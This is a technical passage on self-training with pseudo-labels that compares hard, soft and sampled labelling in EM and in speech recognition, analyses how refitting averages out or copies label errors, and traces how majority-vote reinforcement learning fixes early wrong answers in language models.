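The top row shows the usual objection to hard labels. Zuo, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Training with Differentiable Teacher*, point out that a prediction of 0.51 against 0.49 becomes a label that doesn't record the model's uncertainty. They used softened labels instead and reported large gains in text classification. But they also gave uncertain items less weight and changed how the student model takes account of its teacher, so the gains don't show how much the softer labels contributed.

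For a conditional model, an intermediate γ may only delay the outcome. Suppose the model is flexible enough to match its targets exactly and the pool is relabelled with γ = 0.5 in every round. A probability of 0.60 becomes 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96, and continues towards 1, so the label that started ahead still wins. The slower pace leaves time for gold labels, or for what the model learns from other items, to reverse a weak preference before it becomes near-certain.

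Lücke's method, another compromise, keeps the few most probable labels, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and gives every other label a weight of zero. Hard EM is the case where only one label is kept. If the posterior is 0.5, 0.4 and a hundred further labels with 0.001 each, keeping two gives weights of 0.56 and 0.44. This removes the long tail of unlikely labels but keeps the uncertainty between the top two. A small γ would also remove the tail, but it would exaggerate the difference between the top two.

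### Drawing a label at random

Stochastic EM draws one label for each item from the posterior and treats that label as certain. If 1,000 items each have a posterior of 0.6 for "factory" and 0.4 for "living", hard EM labels all 1,000 "factory". Stochastic EM labels about 600 "factory" and 400 "living", which roughly preserves the proportions.

Sampling also removes the cause of the bias in the two-curve example. If the model is right, the points that receive the label "right" have exactly the distribution of the right-hand curve. Kearns and colleagues show this in one line. Write Q0 and Q1 for the two true curves, with equal shares. The density of points at x that receive label 0 is proportional to

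(Q0(x) + Q1(x)) × Q0(x) / (Q0(x) + Q1(x)) = Q0(x)

When labels are sampled and then kept fixed during the refit, individual labels are often wrong, but each group keeps its tails, and the refit does not tend to push the curves apart. Kearns and colleagues also tried gradient descent on the expected loss of the random labels, which changed the assignment probabilities along with the curves. This separated the groups more than soft EM did.

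According to Celeux, the estimates from stochastic EM keep moving around a point close to the maximum-likelihood estimate, and users usually average them or keep the best one. A random draw can lower the likelihood for a round and so move the algorithm away from a poor stopping point. With a purely conditional model, however, sampled labels add only noise unless they are drawn from a sharpened distribution, with γ below 1.

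### The most probable text and the most probable answer

When the output is a chain of reasoning z followed by an answer y, "the most probable label" can mean two things. One is the most probable whole text. The other is the most probable answer, whatever reasoning leads to it:

(ẑ, ŷ) = argmax over z and y of p(z, y | x)

ŷ = argmax over y of Σ_z p(z, y | x)

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.25 to one wrong solution to a question and 0.05 to each of fifteen right solutions. Hard EM over whole texts would train the model on the wrong solution because it is the most probable text, even though the right answer has a total probability of 0.75. The reverse also happens, when the most probable text is right but many other texts reach the same wrong answer and together have a higher probability.

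A majority vote uses each answer's share of the samples to estimate its total probability, without listing every possible derivation. The estimate is rough when there are few samples. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the less probable one wins 17% of votes with eight samples, and another 23% are tied. With 32 samples, it wins 9% and 7% are tied. More samples make the vote more likely to pick the model's most probable answer, but that answer may still be wrong.

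Greedy decoding estimates neither quantity reliably, because choosing the most probable token at each step can lead away from the most probable text. Suppose a model starts a solution with "First" with probability 0.6 and with "Add" with probability 0.4. After "First", two continuations are equally likely, so each full text has a probability of 0.3. After "Add", one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that full text has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with "First" and therefore misses the more probable text that starts with "Add".

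The answer and the reasoning can have different labeling rules. Huang and colleagues used a hard label for the answer and sampled the reasoning, which sharpens the model's choice of answer while keeping its reasoning varied. Training on the single most probable text would sharpen the reasoning too.

### Why hard labels helped in parsing

Soft EM does well in the two-curve example because the model has the right form. *Viterbi Training Improves Unsupervised Dependency Parsing* (Spitkovsky, Alshawi and colleagues, 2010) studies a model with the wrong form. This model takes the parts of speech in a sentence and predicts a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. The tree is the hidden variable, and accuracy is the percentage of words linked correctly.

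They fitted the model to gold trees from the Wall Street Journal, then removed the trees and continued training on the sentences alone, using either hard or soft EM. They repeated this with 45 training sets, with maximum sentence lengths from 1 to 45 words. Both methods moved away from the supervised solution, but hard EM lost at most 3.7 percentage points of accuracy, while soft EM lost up to 19.1.

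Their explanation is that the model wrongly treats many choices in a sentence as independent, and so gives too much probability to trees that a sensible parser would rule out. The number of possible trees grows exponentially with the length of the sentence, so bad trees can have a large combined probability even if each one is unlikely. Suppose the best tree has 5% of the posterior and thousands of poor trees share the remaining 95%. Hard EM ignores the poor trees, but soft EM gives them 19 times the combined weight of the best one, and refitting on those weights makes them even more probable.

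The pattern across sentence lengths supports this account. Soft EM did better on short sentences but broke down on long ones, where bad trees are most numerous. Hard EM learned poorly from very short sentences but generally handled long ones. Another possible reason for hard EM's success, which Spitkovsky and colleagues also discuss, is that the finished parser outputs the single best tree, and hard EM trains on the same score that the parser uses to pick it. They suggest that soft EM might compare better on a task that depends on the sum over all derivations. By the same logic, training on the single most probable text is better suited to a language model that will answer with one text than to a model whose users will take a vote over several.

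Hard EM also worked when it started with no knowledge of grammar. From a uniform start, with some smoothing of the estimates, it reached 44.8% on a standard test, compared with 44.1% for the best earlier result in the paper's comparison. The best result, 47.9%, came from running soft EM on sentences of up to 15 words, then switching to hard EM and finishing on sentences of up to 45 words.

Because hard EM commits to labels early, it can stop at poor solutions that a period of soft EM can get it out of. *Lateen EM* (Spitkovsky, Alshawi and Jurafsky, 2011) ran hard EM until it stopped, then soft EM until that stopped, and repeated the cycle while it still helped. Across data sets in 19 languages, this raised accuracy by an average of 5.5 points over plain hard EM, but took 6.5 times as many iterations. The same alternation did not improve the accuracy of soft EM.

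The objectives of both soft and hard EM can favour a false model over the true one. Spitkovsky and colleagues showed this with a tiny language of three equally common two-word sentences, two of which have the same words but opposite structures. Their false model rules out one of those two structures. Soft EM maximises likelihood, and the three sentences together have a likelihood of 0.0051 under the false model and 0.0040 under the true one. The gap is wider on hard EM's objective, where the false model scores 0.0051 and the true one 0.0010. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, either method would lead to the false model.

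### Hard labels for question answering

*A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering* (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses hard labels on a more favourable problem. Its data sets give the text of each answer but not how to derive it. For example, the answer to a question about which composer Clara Wieck married in 1840 is Robert Schumann, but his name may occur several times in the document, and only some of those sentences may answer the question. In other tasks, the hidden variable is the equation that produces a known number.

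Min and colleagues first listed the possible solutions for each question, including the correct one. At each update, the model picked the most probable solution on the list, and training made that solution more probable. This brought absolute gains of 2 to 10% over earlier approaches across six tasks. Min and colleagues attribute the gains to the hard updates, which push the model to find the one correct solution.

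The usual alternative is to maximise the total probability of all the candidates on the list. Suppose the model gives the correct mention a probability of 0.3 and an irrelevant one 0.2. Raising both in proportion can increase the total just as well as raising only one, so this objective doesn't require the model to choose between them, whereas a hard update does. Here the gold answer limits the damage from a bad choice, because every candidate at least leads to the right answer. Self-training when the answers are hidden has no such limit, so these results don't carry over to it directly.

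### The best γ in practice

Samdani and colleagues compared values of γ on three language tasks. In the first, a model tagged each word in a text with its part of speech, using a dictionary of the tags that each word can have. With a uniform start and no labelled examples, soft EM was best by a clear margin. With a start based on only five or ten labelled examples, soft EM was no longer the best, and the best γ was usually between 0 and 1.

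This fits a rule of thumb they mention: hard EM needs a good start, while soft EM copes better with a bad one. The parsing experiments are an exception, since hard EM did better there even from a uniform start. The number of implausible labels may explain the difference. A dictionary leaves few possible tags for each word, so soft EM wastes little weight on implausible ones, whereas a long sentence has a vast number of implausible trees.

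Their other two tasks added constraints on the labels. In word alignment, the model has to match the words of a sentence with the words of its translation, and the constraint is that the matches should agree in both directions. Samdani and colleagues chose γ with the help of a development set of just 50 examples. The error rates, in per cent, were as follows:

| Language pair and training size | Soft (γ = 1) | Tuned γ | Hard (γ = 0) |
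|---|---|---|---|
| English to French, 10,000 | 10.63 | 9.10 | 14.76 |
| English to French, 100,000 | 8.16 | 7.05 | 9.17 |
| English to Spanish, 10,000 | 22.24 | 20.80 | 28.19 |
| English to Spanish, 100,000 | 19.49 | 18.75 | 21.62 |

The tuned values were 0.5 or 0.6 for French and 0.7 for Spanish. Soft labels beat hard ones throughout, most clearly on the smaller training sets.

The third task was to find relations in text, such as who works for which organisation. The models were conditional, so soft labels alone would have had no effect on them. Constraints gave them something to learn from, such as the rule that a place must fill the second slot of "located in". The tuned γ averaged between 0.52 and 0.60. The tuned method beat the soft version by a statistically significant margin, but its lead over the hard version was small. Whether soft or hard did better therefore depended on the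 task, while a γ near the middle did well on both.

### Hard, soft and sampled labels in speech recognition

The closest thing to a comparison of all the rules in a modern neural network comes from speech recognition. In *Continuous Soft Pseudo-Labeling in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Collobert and colleagues trained a recogniser on 100 or 10 hours of transcribed speech and about 860 hours of untranscribed speech. The model kept producing new pseudo-labels as it trained, and a cache of recent labels slowed the feedback.

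The recogniser outputs a probability for each character, or for a blank, in every short slice of audio. Many sequences of slices produce the same transcript, because the system merges repeated characters and removes blanks. A sequence of slices therefore plays the role of the reasoning, and the transcript is the answer. The hard label can be the transcript from the most probable sequence, or the transcript with the highest total probability, which the researchers approximated with a search over many candidates. For soft labels, they used the full distribution in each slice. The word error rates on the harder test set, in per cent, were:

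| Pseudo-labels | 100 hours transcribed | 10 hours transcribed |
|---|---|---|
| None (transcribed speech only) | 18.1 | 58.4 |
| Hard, most probable sequence | 8.2 | 19.3 |
| Hard, most probable transcript | 8.3 | 17.3 |
| Sampled | 8.3 | 19.1 |
| Soft | 9.5 | Training failed |
| Soft and hard combined | 8.7 | 20.4 |

Adding up the sequences behind each transcript cut the error rate by two points with 10 hours of data but made no difference with 100. Votes over reasoning might similarly matter most for a weak model, though a recogniser's slices are a much simpler kind of hidden variable.

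Soft labels did badly because the model tended to collapse into predicting a blank for every slice. Likhomanenko and colleagues had expected soft labels to do better than hard ones, since a full distribution contains more information than one transcript. They suspect the training loss explains the difference. The hard-label loss scores the whole transcript, while the soft-label loss scores each slice separately and does nothing to keep the sequence coherent. If they are right, the experiment partly compares two losses. The table also overstates the gap at 100 hours. Soft labels needed a cache ten times as large to stay stable, and with that larger cache hard labels had an error rate of 9.2%, close to the 9.5% for soft labels.

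The collapse happened only when the model learned from its own changing labels. Training on soft labels from a fixed teacher was stable. The sampled labels in the table came from a heavily sharpened distribution, equivalent to γ = 0.4 with 100 hours and 0.15 with 10 hours, so they predictably performed much like hard labels.

Sampling proved more useful in a harder setting. *Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start* (Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues, 2022) skipped the initial training on transcribed speech, so the first pseudo-labels were close to random. It tested each rule in three runs. With 10 hours of transcribed speech and one schedule for replacing old labels, hard labels gave an error rate of 21.4%, but one run failed. Sampling from the model's unsharpened distribution prevented failures but raised the error rate to 31.2%. The best rule, which started with unsharpened samples and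 gradually moved to γ = 0.1, had an error rate of 20.1% and no failed runs.

Berrebbi and colleagues' explanation is that random labels initially stop the model from settling on a degenerate output, such as an empty transcript. Later, when the model's first choice is usually good, the same randomness only adds mistakes. The parsing results follow a similar order, with soft EM first and hard EM afterwards.

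### Choosing a rule

The choice of labelling method depends first on whether the model can learn anything from the likelihood of the unlabelled text. Soft labels are the natural choice for a generative model that describes the data well, because hard labels would distort its probabilities for no gain. If the model has a huge number of possible outputs and most of them are bad, cutting off the tail makes sense, either with a lower γ or by keeping only a few top candidates.

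Self-training a conditional model without constraints on its labels requires some sharpening. Sharpening can help only where the model's favoured answer is usually right, or where the refit uses the good labels to correct the bad ones. For questions with a short final answer, a vote is a sensible way to find the favoured answer, and keeping several derivations that reach it avoids training on a single text. Voting doesn't work for open-ended writing, where no two samples match.

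The inflated confidence in the two-curve example is harmless if a person only needs the trained model's top answer, but it causes problems if the next step depends on the model's probabilities, for example when filtering labels by a confidence threshold.

Choosing between the rules requires gold labels. Training objectives can't settle it, because each rule raises its own objective and the false grammar scored better than the true one on both. 50 aligned examples were enough for Samdani and colleagues, but each contains many word matches. Fifty questions with one answer each would provide much less information. At an accuracy of 84%, the standard error would be about five percentage points, which is larger than most of the differences between rules in these experiments.

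## Refitting on the labels: which errors are averaged out and which are copied

Whichever rule assigns the labels, some will be wrong, and the refit trains on them as if they were correct. The new model is still often more accurate than its labels, because a model that has to fit many items at once can't reproduce every isolated error. How much more accurate it is depends on whether the errors differ from one item to the next.

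### Five similar items

Take a task with two possible labels, and five items so alike that the refitted model will give them all the same label, whichever is most common among their pseudo-labels. The five have the same true label, and each pseudo-label has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the refit fails only when at least three of the five labels are wrong. The probability of that is

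10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

A single round therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. If the errors are fully shared, the five labels are either all right or all wrong, and the refit is wrong 20% of the time, just like its labels. Real errors usually lie somewhere in between. The middle column below assumes that similar items share one error half the time and have independent errors otherwise:

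| Similar items | Independent errors | Shared half the time | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 12.9% | 20% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 10.0% | 20% |

More unlabelled data averages out independent errors but not shared ones, so the error rate alone is a poor guide to how useful labels are for training. If five labels are each wrong 30% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong 16% of the time. They are better training data than five labels that are all wrong together 20% of the time, because the majority of those is also wrong 20% of the time.

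When a language model labels its own training data, it tends to make the same errors on similar questions. It assigns similar probabilities to similar items, and taking the most probable label turns those similar probabilities into identical labels. If the training set has five questions about restaurant bills, a model that tends to leave out the appetiser will probably do so in all five. Sampling 32 solutions to each question and taking a vote averages out random sampling errors, but it doesn't remove this tendency.

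A modest sample of gold labels is enough to check how far similar items share errors. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the errors are independent, the nearest neighbour of a mislabelled item will also be mislabelled about 20% of the time. If the errors are shared, that rate will be much higher.

Averaging out errors also requires a refit that doesn't memorise its labels, and a large network can memorise a great many. In self-training, as noted earlier, a refit on the model's own hard labels can also return the same predictions. Something else in the refit has to favour a different model, and the theories below differ on what that is.

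### What the refit keeps of the old model

*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) studies a learning rule simple enough to show what a refit copies. Each item is a vector of features with a label of +1 or −1. The rule multiplies each vector by its label and averages the results. The classifier then predicts +1 for a new item if its vector's dot product with this average is positive, and −1 if it is negative.

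Suppose the two classes are equally common Gaussian clusters centred at μ and −μ, with variance 1 in every direction. The best classifier then points along μ. An old classifier points along some other direction β, of length 1, and has error rate q. If it labels an unlimited pool and the rule runs on those labels, the new direction is

β_new = (1 − 2q) μ + 2φ(β·μ) β

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The first term is the right answer and the second is a copy of the old classifier. The copy arises because the old classifier used some irrelevant features to decide which items to label +1. Those features are therefore higher on average in the +1 group, and the refit treats them as signs of the label.

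The balance between the terms depends on how far apart the clusters are. Here the old classifier is 60 degrees off in both cases:

| | Clusters far apart | Clusters close together |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of each centre from the midpoint | 2 | 0.5 |
| Length of the correct term | 1.37 | 0.10 |
| Length of the copied term | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Error rate before the refit | 15.9% | 40.1% |
| Error rate after the refit | 2.6% | 38.5% |
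| Lowest possible error rate | 2.3% | 30.9% |

One round of refitting removes nearly all the avoidable error when the clusters are well separated, but mostly reproduces the old classifier when they overlap. The calculation assumes that the irrelevant features vary at random within each cluster. If those features form clusters of their own, the refitted classifier may still rely on them.

### Retraining after random label noise

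Das and colleagues prove that retraining can improve accuracy on a finite data set in which every item has a label, but each label has been flipped independently with probability p. A flat boundary separates the true classes, with a gap between them. They train a classifier on the noisy labels, replace every label with the classifier's prediction, and train once more on the same items. In one simulation with 300 items, 50 features and 40% of the labels wrong, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. When they moved the classes closer together, accuracy was 68% both before and after retraining.

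Retraining provably helps when p is close enough to one half and the number of items n lies in a certain range. For a fixed separation between the classes, with d features and ignoring constant factors, the range is

[d / (1 − 2p)²] × log [d / (1 − 2p)²] ≲ n ≲ d² / (1 − 2p)²

Below the lower limit, the first classifier has too little data for its predictions to be more accurate than the labels it trained on. Das and colleagues think the upper limit may come from their method of proof. The gain is largest when the labels are very noisy. In the error bounds, the exponent for the first classifier contains (1 − 2p)², while the main term for the retrained one contains 1 − 2p. At p = 0.4 these are 0.04 and 0.2, but at p = 0.1 they are 0.64 and 0.8.

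The proof assumes that the first set of labels has independent errors, which isn't true when a language model labels raw text from a prompt. Only the second set comes from a model. Das and colleagues point out that this second set is harder to analyse, because its errors concentrate near the boundary and each predicted label depends on the whole training set. Their theorem covers one round of such labels, and only when the labels before it had random errors. The theorem's setting is closer to fine-tuning a model on hastily collected human labels and then letting it relabel the same texts, provided that the human mistakes are mostly slips and not shared misunderstandings.

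Their experiment on news articles shows how much a model can gain from retraining on its own labels when the errors in the original labels are independent. A randomiser changed some of the labels before training to protect privacy. With four topics and a medium noise setting, it kept the right label 35% of the time and replaced it with each of the three wrong ones about 22% of the time. The right label was still the most common, and a small BERT model (an early language model that reads text but doesn't generate it) reached 69.2% accuracy after training on these labels. Retraining on all its own predictions raised its accuracy to 75.6%.

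A variant that Das and colleagues call consensus-based retraining did better still, at 81.0%. It keeps only the items where the prediction matches the given label. If the errors of the model and the randomiser are independent, the two should agree on about 31% of items, and 79% of those labels should be right. In practice, 32% of items were kept. Selecting by agreement improved label quality more on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. At the noisiest setting, 22% of the given labels and 25% of the predicted ones were right, but 76% were right where the two agreed. Only 11% of the images were kept, yet training on them raised accuracy from 23.5% to 30.0%, compared with 24.4% for retraining on all the predictions.

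These experiments used a validation set with clean labels to decide when to stop training, although Das and colleagues report that retraining also helped without one. They also found gains when the label errors came from real human annotators, a case their theory doesn't cover. The consensus method needs two labels for each item, from sources that make different mistakes. A model labelling its own data is only one source, and relabelling with another prompt may only repeat the error.

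### Wrong labels with right neighbours

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, start from the geometry of the data and don't assume that errors are random. Two items are neighbours if small permitted changes, such as cropping an image, can turn them into the same thing or nearly so. Their theorem has three ingredients:

- Expansion: any small group of items in a class has a neighbourhood at least c times as large as the group.
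- Separation: permitted changes seldom turn an item of one class into an item of another. Let s be the share of items for which they can.
- Consistency: training penalises a classifier for changing its prediction when an item undergoes a permitted change.

Suppose c is 6 and 10% of a class has wrong pseudo-labels, including a group that makes up 5% of the class. The group's neighbourhood is at least six times as large as the group, so it covers at least 30% of the class. Since only 10% of the class is wrongly labelled, at least 20% of the class is in the neighbourhood and has the right label. A consistent classifier must give the group and its neighbours the same label. It can contradict the wrong labels on 5% of the class or the right labels on at least 20%, so it fits the pseudo-labels better by correcting the group. This extends the majority vote among five similar items to a whole class.

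The theorem requires that fewer than a third of the labels in every class are wrong and that expansion is above 3. The classifier that best meets the combined objective then satisfies

error ≤ [2 / (c − 1)] × (pseudo-label error) + [2c / (c − 1)] × s

In this bound, c is the smaller of the expansion factor and one divided by the highest error rate in any class. With 10% of labels wrong in every class, an expansion factor of 6 and perfect separation (s = 0), the error falls to at most 4%. If s is 1% instead, the bound rises to 6.4%. At c = 3, the first term equals the pseudo-label error, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

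Language models may not meet these conditions. The limit of one third applies to each class, so a model that is right 90% of the time overall could still mislabel most of a rare class. Ordinary fine-tuning on pseudo-labels has no consistency penalty, although a network's tendency to treat similar texts alike may have part of the same effect. Wei and colleagues tested expansion by searching for correctly classified neighbours of misclassified images, but the images came from a generative model, so the test provides little evidence about text.

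This theorem seems especially unsuited to reasoning problems. Changing a number in a maths question usually changes the answer, so the permitted changes are mostly rewordings. The rewordings of one question then have only each other as neighbours, so the expansion factor of that group is 1. If the model gets every version wrong, no neighbour has the right label. A maths model can still improve by learning a method from other questions, but the theorem does not describe that kind of generalisation.

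### How good the first labeller must be

The two-cluster calculation follows a single refit. In *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021) analyse repeated small updates. They assume two equally common, round clusters and a linear classifier. After each gradient step, the current classifier labels a fresh batch of unlabelled items. If its initial error rate is below a fixed constant, its error rate comes within ε of the lowest possible after roughly d/ε² unlabelled items, up to a constant factor. If the clusters are far enough apart, the number of gold labels needed for a good enough start grows with d but not with the desired final accuracy.

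In the proof, training on correctly labelled items turns the classifier towards the best direction, while training on wrongly labelled items can turn it away. The first effect is always stronger when the error rate is below the constant. Frei and colleagues also rescale the classifier to length 1 after each step so that it can't reduce the training loss just by making its scores larger, a shortcut that entropy minimisation also allows.

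The theorem's limit on the starting error is much stricter than the word "weak" in the title suggests. The limit depends on the loss function and on how densely the items gather around the centre of each cluster. For Gaussian clusters and the usual logistic loss, it is at most 0.08%, or one error in about 1,200 items. Few language models label a task that accurately before self-training, and those that do have little left to gain. Proofs of this kind often produce limits that are much stricter than necessary, and in the calculation with far-apart clusters, self-training worked despite a starting error of 15.9%. The theorem is therefore better evidence that a threshold exists than of where it lies. It also doesn't cover data that don't form two round clusters, which includes almost any collection of text.

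### Unlabelled text and naive Bayes

Nigam, McCallum and colleagues (1999), in *Text Classification from Labeled and Unlabeled Documents using EM*, tested this on real documents with a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the words of a document as independent once its class is known. Naive Bayes is generative, so soft EM can train it on unlabelled text. They first trained the classifier on the gold-labelled documents, then ran soft EM on the labelled and unlabelled documents together.

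In one run on university web pages, refitting averaged out the peculiarities of a labelled page because other pages of its class didn't share them. The classifier started with a single gold-labelled page for each of four classes. Its course page described an artificial intelligence course at Dartmouth, so the words it most associated with courses included "artificial", "intelligence" and "dartmouth". After two rounds on 2,500 unlabelled pages, the list included words that recurred across course pages, such as "lecture", "due", "homework" and "exam". Accuracy eventually rose from 50% to 71%.

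Across many runs, unlabelled documents helped most when gold labels were scarce. The newsgroup articles came from 20 discussion groups, with a pool of 10,000 unlabelled articles:

| Data set | Documents with gold labels | Accuracy without the pool | Accuracy with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup articles | 20 | 20% | 35% |
| Newsgroup articles | 300 | 52% | 66% |
| Newsgroup articles | 5,500 | 76% | 78% |
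| University web pages | 4 | 40% | 55% |
| University web pages | 240 | 81% | 79% |

The last row shows a loss in accuracy. Nigam and colleagues suspect that the groups that best fit the unlabelled pages don't quite match the four classes. The refit used 240 gold-labelled pages and 2,500 unlabelled ones, so the unlabelled pages carried 91% of the weight. When the researchers used the gold-labelled pages to choose a lower weight for the unlabelled ones, they got 5%, and accuracy was 82%.

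A small pool also did harm when there were few gold labels. They attribute this to naive Bayes, which counts related words as separate evidence and so assigns probabilities close to 0 or 1. Soft EM then behaves almost like hard EM, with much the same bias towards certainty. The harm disappeared with a larger pool, which they think smoothed out the overconfident labels.

The clearest losses came from Reuters news stories, where the task was to find the stories on one topic. Nigam and colleagues set the classifier's threshold so that precision (the share of selected stories that belonged to the topic) equalled recall (the share of the topic's stories that were selected), and reported that common value. Adding 7,000 unlabelled stories lowered this value from 44.3% to 34.1% for shipping and from 49.4% to 40.3% for foreign exchange. The model had to describe all the other topics with a single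 set of word frequencies, which doesn't fit a mixture of wheat, interest rates and company takeovers.

### Why the wrong model can make more data harmful

Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo, in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks*, explain such losses for generative classifiers. If a share λ of the data has gold labels, maximum-likelihood fitting on a very large data set finds the parameters that maximise

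λ E[log p(x, y | θ)] + (1 − λ) E[log p(x | θ)]

The first term measures how well the model fits the texts and labels together, and the second measures how well it fits the texts alone. If the model family contains the true distribution, the same θ maximises both terms, so unlabelled data only make the estimate less variable, and accuracy improves. If the family doesn't contain it, the two terms can have different maxima. Adding unlabelled data lowers λ, the weight on the first term, and moves the solution towards the second term's maximum, which may classify worse.

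A small example shows how far apart these maxima can be. A pool contains equal numbers of favourable book reviews, unfavourable book reviews, favourable film reviews and unfavourable film reviews. Ten words appear in every book review and no film review, and three others appear in every favourable review and no unfavourable one. The task is to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones using naive Bayes, with one set of word frequencies for each label.

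If the model groups the reviews by verdict, it gets every label right, but within each group the ten subject words look like ten separate coin flips, so each review has probability 1/2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/2,048. If it groups them by subject, only the three verdict words look random, and each review has probability 1/2 × (1/2)³, or 1/16. Grouping by subject therefore fits the unlabelled reviews better, even though it gets half the verdicts wrong. If the model had trained only on gold labels, and had enough of them, it would have found the right grouping.

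Giving each label two sets of word frequencies, one for books and one for films, solves the problem. Each review then has its true probability of 1/4, and the grouping that best explains the text also gives the correct verdicts. Nigam and colleagues similarly described the other topics in the Reuters stories with several sets of word frequencies. With the unlabelled stories included, this raised the result for shipping from 34.1% to 52.5%, and for foreign exchange from 40.3% to 56.9%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they picked the best number of sets for each trial. For stories about interest rates, the larger model still did better without the unlabelled stories, at 54.9% against 52.3%.

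Cozman and colleagues answer two common objections to their findings. Numerical trouble in EM cannot fully explain the losses, because their analysis concerns the exact maximum of the likelihood, not the point where an algorithm stops. They also argue that having a wrong model does not make the losses unsurprising, because every classifier is an inexact model, yet extra gold labels almost always help. In their test on the Adult database of census records, adding unlabelled records improved a naive Bayes classifier trained with 30 gold labels but worsened one trained with many more.

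Cozman and colleagues' analysis doesn't apply directly to a language model fine-tuned to give a label after a text, because such a model has no term for p(x), so the likelihood of the pool can't move it towards another grouping. Hard labels can still have a similar effect. If the model's first labels depend partly on whether a review is about a book or a film, its "favourable" group will contain too many of one kind, and the refit will copy that bias. Book and film reviews also form well-separated clusters, so a boundary between them is easy to fit and leaves few doubtful cases. The wrong labels on favourable film reviews would then be shared errors, with no correctly labelled film reviews nearby to average them out.

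## Repeating the loop: how early errors become fixed

A single refit copies the errors that similar items share. When the loop repeats, the refitted model writes the next set of labels, so the copied errors go into another refit. Take the restaurant bill again, and a model that answers $96 in 60% of its samples and the correct $108 in the other 40%. Suppose the pool holds many versions of this question. The model answers each one three times, the majority answer becomes the pseudo-label, and the refitted model gives the wrong answer as often as it occurs among the labels. If p is the probability of the wrong answer, it wins the vote when at least two of the three samples contain it, so

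p_new = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

Starting from 0.60, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90, 0.97 and then above 0.99. The wrong answer starts out more probable, so it usually becomes the label. Training on that label makes it more probable still, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The model learns nothing new about restaurant bills in these six rounds, and the probability of $108 would have risen in the same way if it had started at 0.60.

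*Co-RL* (2026) derives the same behaviour for a method that rewards samples for agreeing with the majority. With two possible answers, the one above 50% keeps rising and the other keeps falling. If both are at exactly 50%, they stay there until a small disturbance tips the model towards one of them. In the three-sample example, a small lead over 50% grows by about half in each round, so a wrong answer that starts at 51% reaches 60% in only about six rounds. In 2019, Arazo and colleagues analysed this kind of feedback in pseudo-labelling as confirmation bias.

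Most recent experiments on the loop use reinforcement learning. The model samples a group of answers, the samples that agree with the majority get a reward of 1, the others get 0, and one small update makes the rewarded samples more probable. Each update is in effect a very short round. GRPO, the standard method mentioned earlier, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If a share v of the group agrees with the majority, the samples get these weights:

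agreeing samples: +√((1 − v) / v)

dissenting samples: −√(v / (1 − v))

When 24 of 32 samples agree, each majority sample has a weight of +0.58 and each dissenting sample −1.73. When 31 agree, the weights are +0.18 and −5.57. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that the penalty on dissent grows without limit as the vote approaches unanimity, although in a group of 32 it can't exceed 5.57. So if the majority is wrong, the last correct sample gets the strongest push downwards. Once all 32 samples agree, every weight is zero, so the question has no further effect on training and only updates from other questions can change the model's answer to it.

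### Two pools of 100 questions

Suppose that every question ends at whichever answer was most frequent at the start. Two pools with nearly the same starting accuracy then go in opposite directions:

| | Questions | Right answer at the start | Top wrong answer at the start | Right answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 60 | 60% | 40% or less | 100% |
| | 40 | 30% | 50% | 0% |
| Pool B | 30 | 60% | 40% or less | 100% |
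| | 70 | 40% | 50% | 0% |

In pool A, mean accuracy rises from 48% (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30%) to 60%. In pool B, it falls from 46% (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40%) to 30%. The outcome depends on how many questions start with the right answer as the model's most likely answer, so mean starting accuracy is a poor predictor of it.

Even in pool A, self-training has only made a single sample as good as a vote among many samples from the original model, which would already have got all 60 questions right. This saves computation, but on these assumptions it has not solved any question that the vote got wrong. On the other 40 questions, accuracy has fallen from 30% to zero. Before training, eight samples would have included at least one right answer on about 98 of the 100 questions. Afterwards, they do so on only 60, so the model is much less useful to anyone who planned to sample several answers and check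 them.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, report the same trade-off in real models. They trained the models on the test questions without gold answers, using majority votes as rewards. On problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 22.4% to 40.7%, but the share of problems with at least one right answer in eight samples fell from 63.9% to 55.4%. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, average accuracy rose from 17.5% to 21.1%, while the share with at least one right answer fell from 49.4% to 31.3%.

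He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a theory of voting and of rewards based on the model's own confidence, and conclude that all of these methods sharpen the starting model's distribution. Sharpening helps when the model's confidence matches correctness and fails badly when it doesn't. In their experiments, every method first improved the model and then made it worse, and the timing of the decline depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. The pools simplify this picture in at least two ways: trained models sometimes solve questions that their starting majority got wrong, and the leading answer doesn't always win.

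### When the runner-up wins

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied which answer a model settles on for a question. They used ten-option multiple-choice questions, mostly trained on one question at a time, and stopped when one option reached 95% probability. In separate runs, they kept training on sets of questions for 300 steps, and none of the 1,792 answers that had settled changed afterwards.

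If two answers start close together, the luck of the first few votes can decide between them. In one simulation with eight samples per vote, the runner-up won 30% of the time. For the simplest case, in which training can adjust each answer separately, Hwang and colleagues prove that for small steps

P(runner-up wins) ≈ Φᶜ(gap / (σ√η))

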